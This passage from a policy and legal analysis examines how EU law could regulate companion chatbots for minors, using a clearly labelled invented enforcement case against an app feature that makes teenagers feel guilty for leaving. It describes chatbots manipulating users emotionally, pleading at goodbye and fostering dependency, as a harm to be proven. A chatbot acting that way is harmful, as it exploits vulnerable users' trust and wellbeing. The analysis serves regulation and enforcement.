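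The proposal takes a milder approach to addictive design. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive use, but companies would mainly have to let people switch such features off. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), no EU legislative text had used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions before this proposal and the one on children described below.

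*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) compares this to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through a series of inconvenient choices. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents aren't a representative sample, but the comparison to cookie banners is sound, because a tired teenager is unlikely to search the settings for a switch that stops clingy farewells.

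The DFA's definitions would be more useful to authorities. They would make clear that continuing to use a service is a consumer decision, a point that currently rests on non-binding guidance. They would also recognise vulnerability that comes from a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome both changes. The definition of vulnerability might cover a recently bereaved adult, whom the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not clearly protect. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, and Domínguez de Olazábal objects that a company can exploit someone who is merely exhausted or lonely.

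The proposal would also change what an authority has to prove. Any breach of the new digital fairness rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority would have to prove the breach, such as a missing off switch, but not that it affected anyone's decision. An expert report for the Commission went further in July 2026, recommending that companies have to show that their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi (2026) wanted companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests as evidence that they comply. The DFA is not known to contain a general reversal of the burden of proof. There is a good argument for one, at least for children, because the company has experiments and usage data that the authority lacks.

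### Companion chatbots in the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission addresses companion chatbots more directly in the EU KIDS Act, which it proposed on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would apply to companion and general chatbots that minors can access (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to assess risks before deployment and avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Social networks and games would not be allowed to activate such a chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

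The same article contains a much more specific rule. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. If the fifteen-year-old told the chatbot on Monday about an upcoming exam, it should not ask about the exam on Thursday. An inspector could check this in minutes with a test account.

Roeingh points out that memory also protects children, because a chatbot that has no record of the suicidal thoughts a child described yesterday may fail to take them into account today. The safety exception addresses this, but it also gives a company a reason to keep storing the most intimate parts of a conversation. An inspector would then have to find out how the company uses them.

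The table compares what an inspector could check under each set of rules and whether the rules would stop the chatbot's plea at bedtime.

| Law | What an inspector would check | Effect on the bedtime plea |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | How the chatbot responds to test users posing as minors | Could prohibit it, depending on how authorities interpret "extreme emotional responses" |
| California's SB 243 | Notices and three-hour reminders on a minor's account; the published crisis protocol and replies to test messages | None |
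| New York's companion law | Notices on any account; replies to test messages about self-harm | None |
| DFA blacklist (proposal) | Recordings of screens and notifications | Could prohibit repeated pleas |
| DFA Article 17 (proposal) | Whether an off switch exists and works | Could stop it if the user finds the switch |
| KIDS Act memory rule (proposal) | Whether a new conversation draws on an old one | Would leave the chatbot less personal material to use |
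| KIDS Act dependency rule (proposal) | The provider's risk assessment; test conversations over several weeks | Would probably prohibit a pattern of such pleas |

### The case for specific rules

Domínguez de Olazábal argues for a list of banned design features on practical grounds. Existing consumer law often prohibits dark patterns, yet they have spread, partly because authorities must establish unfairness through a complex assessment each time. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) for a similar reason in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. It expects the DFA to provide clearer rules.

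Clear rules are also fairer to companies. They would avoid the dispute over whether the Digital Services Act gave TikTok and Meta enough warning about their feeds. A company that knows exactly what the law prohibits can comply before anyone is harmed, and an authority can fine it if it does not.

According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the DFA consultation that existing law already covers these harms. If it already covers the practices on the blacklist, banning those practices by name should require little change from a law-abiding company. Their argument is stronger as an objection to overlapping rules, since one feature could fall under the DFA, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, with different authorities responsible for each.

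Enforcement can still be slow when a law lists the practices it bans. The Dutch Fortnite case took more than six years to reach a first court ruling, although the fine was entirely for blacklisted practices. The list made the violations easier to prove, but the company could still contest how the ban applied to its advertisements.

### How companies could redesign around a list

The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show how a narrow ban could backfire. If a law prohibited chatbots from making users feel guilty about leaving, a company could comply by having its chatbot hint that it had one more thing to say. Judging by those experiments, the hint would keep users longer than guilt would and put them off less.

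The DFA addresses this in two ways. The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law, and Article 29 would prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the digital fairness rules. Sibony and colleagues support the power to update the blacklist and want it to cover the whole list, not only the digital section. However, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be disputes over how far the Commission can extend outright bans without the legislature. Article 29 also has a weakness. To enforce it, an authority would have to show that the new design undermines the old rule, which requires the kind of judgement a list is meant to avoid.

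Specific rules can also remove features people value. Roeingh accepts that AI companions can comfort lonely teenagers, and Goutbeek (2026), in a European Policy Centre paper, considers both their benefits and harms and treats design as central. A ban on memory or affection would affect every user, including those whose use is under control. It might also fail to prevent the strongest attachment, which Kirk and colleagues found with a moderately warm chatbot, not the warmest.

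Harm that develops through conversation is the hardest to cover with a list of banned features. Roeingh imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. A caring relative could send any one of these messages, but over several months the child may stop confiding in anyone else. An inspector could not detect this from a screenshot, and a list of banned phrases would prohibit many harmless expressions of affection.

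### The case for open standards

An authority needs a broader rule for techniques that a ban doesn't name. The DSA Observatory (2026) proposed that the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) make exploiting "digital vulnerability" a breach of professional diligence. This would cover techniques nobody has thought of yet, and a company could not escape the rule by changing a button or a phrase. That matters for chatbots, which can pick up new techniques in training.

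The drawback is uncertainty about what the standard prohibits. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that the line between attachment and dependency is unclear. Providers would have to predict where that line is before launching a product, and cautious ones might withdraw instead, as the Chinese companies did. Less cautious providers could continue for years while authorities and courts worked out what the standard meant.

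A law can combine a list of banned features with a general prohibition, as the DFA does for dark patterns. This works only if complying with the list is not a defence under the general prohibition. Domínguez de Olazábal raises this problem with the off switch, which a company might present as proof that an otherwise manipulative feature is lawful.

It also helps to write specific rules about what a chatbot does to the user rather than the words it uses. The exit rule in China's draft is a good model because it would cover chatbots that make users feel guilty for leaving, hint at something to make them curious, or pretend to grab their arm. Investigators could test compliance with the method De Freitas and colleagues used, and adults could still have an affectionate companion until they wanted to stop. The rule would need an exception for users whose goodbye suggests they are about to harm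 themselves, because the chatbot should then keep trying to connect them with help.

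## Building a case: which evidence proves which element

No rule in force in the EU specifically requires a chatbot to let users go when they say goodbye. An authority that wants to stop a companion app from making children feel guilty about leaving therefore has to rely on a broader ban, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. It must show that the app exploits a vulnerability due to age and materially distorts children's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

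Suppose a companion app has 200,000 users aged 13 to 17 in the EU. When a user says goodbye, a feature called "soft exit" instructs the language model to answer emotionally and mention something the user has confided. The app, its company and all figures about them are invented.

### Step 1: exploitation

In an invented example, the authority opens test accounts registered to 14-year-olds and to adults, and sends 600 scripted goodbyes from each group. The app makes the user feel guilty in 240 of the children's conversations (40%) and 132 of the adults' (22%). The gap is 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 23), so chance is a poor explanation for it.

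The interval assumes 600 independent conversations, but the testers might have used 60 scripts ten times each. If the gap varied between scripts with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would widen to about 10 to 26 points. The authority should report the wider interval, because the company's expert will calculate it anyway.

The gap could arise because the app uses the registered age or because the model responds to the way children write. To find out which, the testers can send identical messages from both kinds of account. If the gap remains, the authority has nearly direct evidence that the app treats users differently because they are children. If it disappears, the authority can still argue, though less strongly, that the app makes use of a vulnerability, because writing like a child is part of being one.

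The company will cite the 22% to argue that the app pleads with everyone. This is a reasonable defence under point (b), because the Commission's Guidelines assign tricks that work regardless of age to point (a). The authority should therefore rely on point (a) as a fallback, despite its extra conditions.

The authority also needs to show that soft exit causes the guilt-inducing replies. If the same scripts produce such replies to only 3% of the children's goodbyes when soft exit is off, the authority can attribute most of the replies to the feature. Without that link, the company could say that its own experiments on soft exit concerned something other than these replies.

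### Step 2: distortion

Before launching soft exit, the company tested it for eight weeks, randomly giving it to 10,000 minors and withholding it from another 10,000. In these invented results, 30% of the minors with the feature stayed for at least ten minutes after their first goodbye, compared with 12% of those without it. The gap is again 18 points, but the interval is only about 17 to 19 because the groups are large.

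The experiment also allows a conclusion about individuals. About 12% of minors stay without the feature and 30% stay with it, so at most 12 of every 30 who stayed with it would have stayed anyway. The other 18, or at least 60%, stayed because of the feature. The authority cannot tell which minors these were, but soft exit probably changed the behavior of a randomly chosen minor who stayed with it.

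The company could reply that ten minutes is not the substantial influence the Guidelines require, and nobody knows how a court would measure that. The authority's best answer is that the minors had just said they wanted to leave. It can support this with logs showing how many said goodbye again.

Without the company's experiment, the authority would have to rely on published studies, which mostly tested adults in short conversations. The company might therefore be tempted to leave the results out of its reply. Article 99(5) of the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, much less than the maximum for a prohibited practice. The authority should therefore ask for experiments by name and look for references to them in other documents.

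### Step 3: harm

The experiment recorded heavy night-time use, defined by the company as more than an hour in the app between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least four nights a week. In the invented results, the rate was 5.2% with soft exit and 4.0% without, a difference of 1.2 percentage points with an uncertainty interval of about 0.6 to 1.8. Across all 200,000 minors, that would be about 2,400 extra cases, with a range of about 1,200 to 3,600.

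Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the feature had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in roughly one experiment in 20,000. Even if the company had recorded 40 outcomes and the authority had picked the worst, the probability of finding such a gap would be about 1 in 500. Extending the result to all minors is less certain, because it assumes the test group resembled the rest and the effect lasts.

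It remains open whether this is "significant harm". Using an app at night is not itself an injury. Some of these teenagers may sleep late the next day, and others might have spent the same hour on another app. The company's data would not show either. The European Commission wants the severity of harm judged by "objective and observable effects", and recorded usage time is at most an indirect sign of them. The authority can answer that losing sleep on four nights a week is frequent, that the users are children, and that the Guidelines list lack of sleep among the possible consequences of an addictive game.

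The figures are also less favourable to a claimant here than for distortion. Of the 5.2% who were heavy night-time users with the feature, up to 4.0 percentage points would have been heavy night-time users without it, so soft exit may be responsible for only 23% of these cases. A family suing over one child's sleepless nights would struggle to prove causation with that figure, even though the evidence of an effect on the group is strong.

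A related dispute concerns the words "reasonably likely". Suppose only 1 in 100 of the extra heavy users became seriously ill. The company would say that serious harm was unlikely for any given child, while the authority would say that 24 children could be expected to fall ill, so the app was very likely to harm somebody. The authority's reading is more sensible, because the ban also covers systems that nobody has used yet, and these have no particular user whose risk could be assessed. However, the company has some support from Article 5(1)(b), which refers to harm to "that person or another person".

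### What clinical evidence would add

Clinicians could use diagnostic interviews to establish whether teenagers' night-time chatbot use comes with a recognised problem such as insomnia, depression or anxiety. Wrist sensors could measure sleep without relying on the teenagers' memory. Unlike dependence on a chatbot, insomnia has established diagnostic criteria.

Bad sleepers may use the app at night simply because they are awake, so the clinicians should compare the two randomised groups. But if 10% of minors had insomnia without soft exit and 10.6% had it with soft exit, each group would need about 40,000 minors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many as the company tested.

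It would be cheaper to interview only the heavy night-time users, 520 with the feature and 400 without. The clinicians would not be told which minors had the feature. Suppose they diagnosed insomnia in 30% of each group, or 156 and 120 minors. Each group was drawn from 10,000 minors, so the feature is associated with 36 extra cases of heavy night-time use combined with insomnia per 10,000. That would be about 720 cases among 200,000 minors, with a wide range of roughly 70 to 1,400.

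Even this would not prove that soft exit caused the insomnia. The feature might have drawn teenagers who already had insomnia into the app at night, which would raise the count. The clinicians would have to ask when the insomnia began and check whether it improved after the company removed the feature. Some families would also refuse to take part, perhaps including those with the most serious problems. Still, a result like this would shift the argument from screen time to a diagnosed condition.

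### Step 4: foreseeability and safeguards

Internal documents are most useful here. In the invented file, a safety engineer warns in March that teenagers "can't put it down at night". The experiment ends in May and confirms the warning. In June, a product manager rejects a proposal to disable soft exit after 10 p.m. because it would reduce daily use by 3%, and the company launches the feature for everyone.

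The authority does not strictly need these messages to prove foreseeability, because the Commission judges it objectively. Published research on manipulative farewells and children's attachment to chatbots might be enough. But the messages make it much harder to call the harm unforeseeable, and they help show intent or negligence when the authority sets the fine. They also show that the company knew about the night-time use from May onwards and kept the feature on.

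The company will list its safeguards, such as a crisis hotline and a break reminder after three hours. The authority should ask what each one achieved. A reminder after three hours does nothing about a ten-minute extension at midnight, and the company's own experiment shows that heavy night-time use rose with the reminder in place. The app has no quiet hours and no separate instructions for minors, although the company could have added both cheaply.

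Using a company's experiment as evidence against it could discourage other companies from experimenting. The objective standard partly prevents this, because a failure to test is no excuse. Authorities could also treat a company more leniently if it tested a feature, found a problem and promptly removed it.

### How much each kind of evidence can prove

No court has ranked evidence under Article 5, so the ratings below are a judgement based on the invented case and the earlier audits, experiments and enforcement cases.

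| Evidence | Exploitation of age | Distortion of behaviour | Significant harm | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with matched child and adult accounts | Strong | Weak, as no real user takes part | None | Moderate, since the company could have run it |
| Company's randomised experiment on minors | Weak without an adult comparison | Strong | Moderate for lost sleep, weak for illness | Strong from the date of the results |
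| Logs of real conversations | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Internal messages and design documents | Strong if they mention minors | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Published experiments on other people | Weak | Moderate | Weak so far | Moderate |
| Clinical study of the randomised groups | None | Weak | Strong | Weak, unless the company had it earlier |
| Complaints and personal accounts | Moderate | Weak | Weak on cause, useful on severity | Strong if the company received them |
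| Tests of the safeguards | Weak | Weak | None | Strong |

Only a clinical study is strong evidence of harm. Such a study takes longer to produce than any other kind of evidence, and it is the only kind an authority is unlikely to find in a company's files. At least two independent kinds of evidence can support each of the other elements.

### How certain the authority must be

The AI Act does not set a standard of proof. National law sets it in national cases, as long as it does not make EU law practically impossible to enforce or treat EU law less favourably than similar national rules. The Court of Justice applied this principle to proof in *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian competition case about online travel agencies. The same evidence could therefore be enough to prove a violation in one country but not in another.

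Competition law is probably the best guide for cases the AI Office brings, since the Commission has long imposed large fines under it. EU courts require "sufficiently precise and consistent" evidence. Individual documents do not have to meet that standard alone, because the court looks at the evidence as a whole. The company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt.

The standard of proof applies to the elements as the Act defines them, so the authority must firmly convince a court that harm was reasonably likely, not that it occurred. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to show its prediction about competition was more likely than not to be right. A court might demand more for a fine than for blocking a merger. Or it might accept a lower probability where children's health is at stake, since "reasonably likely" need not mean "more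 likely than not".

### Experts and statistics in court

EU courts have accepted statistics for decades, particularly in discrimination cases. In *Enderby* (1993), which concerned the pay of British speech therapists, the Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether the figures covered enough people, whether they reflected chance or short-term effects, and whether they appeared significant in general. The company's experiment covered enough people, and its results are unlikely to be due to chance. Eight weeks may be too short to rule out a temporary effect, so the authority should also request usage data from after the launch.

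An authority can also lose a case because of its statistics. In 2022, the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel, largely because it found errors and gaps in the Commission's economic analysis of Intel's rebates. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. An authority that includes the figure of 2,400 extra cases in its decision will have to defend every assumption behind it, so it should present the figure as an estimate, and its finding of a violation should not depend on that number.

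Courts do not always require scientific certainty about causation. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer one from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but not to presume one automatically whenever certain facts were present. The claim was for compensation, not a fine, and the ruling does not mean that the vaccine causes the disease. But it does suggest that a case can succeed without a clinical trial.

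Both sides would bring experts. The Guidelines call for an objective judgement based on "universally accepted criteria", including technical and scientific ones. Psychologists have few such criteria for unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, so the authority would have a stronger case if it relied on evidence about sleep and school attendance. Epic's expert could not defeat the Dutch Fortnite case, which required only a plausible influence on children. A similar expert could be more effective against a case that requires significant harm.

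### Whether an authority can use outside audits

Researchers or campaign groups may have tested the app before the authority did, and EU law has no general rule against using their results. In *Dalmine* (2007), a case about a steel tube cartel, the Court of Justice confirmed that courts evaluate evidence freely, based on its reliability, and accepted the use of a document from an anonymous source. The EU's general product surveillance law also lets national authorities use any information or finding as evidence, whatever its format. National courts may have stricter rules, for example if researchers broke the law to obtain the material. Breaking an app's terms of use by giving a false age is less serious, but the company would certainly raise it.

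The company must have a real chance to challenge the results. In *Steffensen* (2003), German authorities had analysed food samples without giving the manufacturer the chance to get a second opinion, which EU law guaranteed. The Court of Justice told the national court to exclude the results if using them would make the hearing unfair. It was particularly concerned about technical evidence that judges cannot easily assess and that may decide the case.

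A chatbot audit has a similar problem if the tested version is no longer available. Researchers should therefore give the authority complete conversations, scripts and labelling rules. The authority could disclose the scripts it relied on and write new ones for later tests.

The safest approach is for the authority to treat an outside audit as a reason to investigate, then repeat part of the audit itself. If researchers found guilt-inducing replies in 38% of their tests and the authority finds them in 40% of its own, the two results together are more persuasive than either alone. The authority's staff can also testify about how they ran their tests.

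### The same file under other laws

The case file is easier to use under consumer, platform or data protection law, because none of these laws requires proof of significant harm for the violations in question.

| Step | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | UCPD | DSA, Article 28 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Required | Pressure or another unfair practice | Not required; minors must have access | Not required; the authority examines how the app uses data |
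| Distortion | Required | A likely effect on a decision | Not required | Not required |
| Significant harm | Required, actual or reasonably likely | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Foreseeability and safeguards | Part of the Commission's test | Effect on children must be foreseeable | Inadequate protection is the violation | A missing risk assessment can be a violation |

Under the UCPD, the authority could argue that soft exit puts undue pressure on an ordinary teenager to keep using the service. The audit shows the pressure, and the company's experiment is stronger evidence of an effect than the law requires. The night-time figures and the clinical study are unnecessary. The main uncertainty is whether a court would count staying in a conversation as a consumer decision. The authority could reduce this uncertainty if the experiment also recorded an increase in subscriptions.

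If the app counts as an online platform under the DSA, the authority would have to show that the company did not take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors. The main evidence would be the lack of quiet hours and the rejected proposal from June. The experiment would help show that a measure was needed, but the authority would not have to prove that any child changed their behaviour.

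With 200,000 minors, the app is probably far too small for the DSA's rules on systemic risks to apply. A very large platform's risk assessment would deserve attention. After three rounds of these assessments, the DSA Observatory found that platforms had largely avoided examining their own engagement-driven design and tended to focus on "bad actors" instead.

Data protection law places much of the burden of proof on the company. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, including fairness, and the Court of Justice confirmed in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that companies bear this burden. If the authority showed that soft exit reuses what children have confided, the company would have to explain why this is fair.

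If the authority wants a quick result, it should start with data protection or consumer law and keep the file for a later AI Act case. Prohibiting the feature under either law would protect the same children without a dispute over how much lost sleep counts as significant harm. An AI Act case makes more sense if the authority wants a precedent on exploitation or the company has ignored a milder order.

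### Proposals to shift the burden of proof

Article 12 of the UCPD already lets a court or authority shift the burden of proof for factual claims to the company, and treat those claims as false if the company does not prove them. If the app's advertising said that soft exit "supports healthy habits", the company could have to produce evidence. This does not help with a plea such as "please stay", which contains no factual claim.

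Before proposing the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), the Commission asked for views on a broader reversal of the burden of proof when consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining the information they need, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommended that businesses prove their compliance once consumers signal potential misconduct. The DSA Observatory supported a proposal, from a report by Micklitz and colleagues, that a company give a meaningful explanation and disclose the relevant evidence once there is an indication of an unfair practice.

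Business groups were opposed. Svenskt Näringsliv (2025), the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, urged the Commission to be cautious about any reversal in favour of claimants. The German e-commerce association bevh complains that the DFA would make traders prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable customers (APA-OTS, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel*, 2026).

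According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban on advertising to minors based on profiling applies where a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. An authority would ordinarily have to prove that knowledge. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer is a minor, and the blog considers the ban narrower than the headlines suggest.

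The stronger objection is that a fine resembles a criminal penalty, so the company should not have to prove its innocence. But EU law allows presumptions that a company can rebut. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer had a pay system that its staff could not understand, and women earned less on average. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A companion app is at least as hard for outsiders to understand, although *Danfoss* did not involve a fine.

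The trigger for requiring disclosure matters more than the principle of requiring it. A single complaint would not be enough, because a competitor or an angry customer could then force a company to open its files. The hypothetical audit, which found an 18-point gap between children and adults, would be a fair trigger. The company would then have to produce its experiment on minors and explain why it kept the feature on. If it had never run one, the company would bear the burden of that uncertainty instead of the children using its app.
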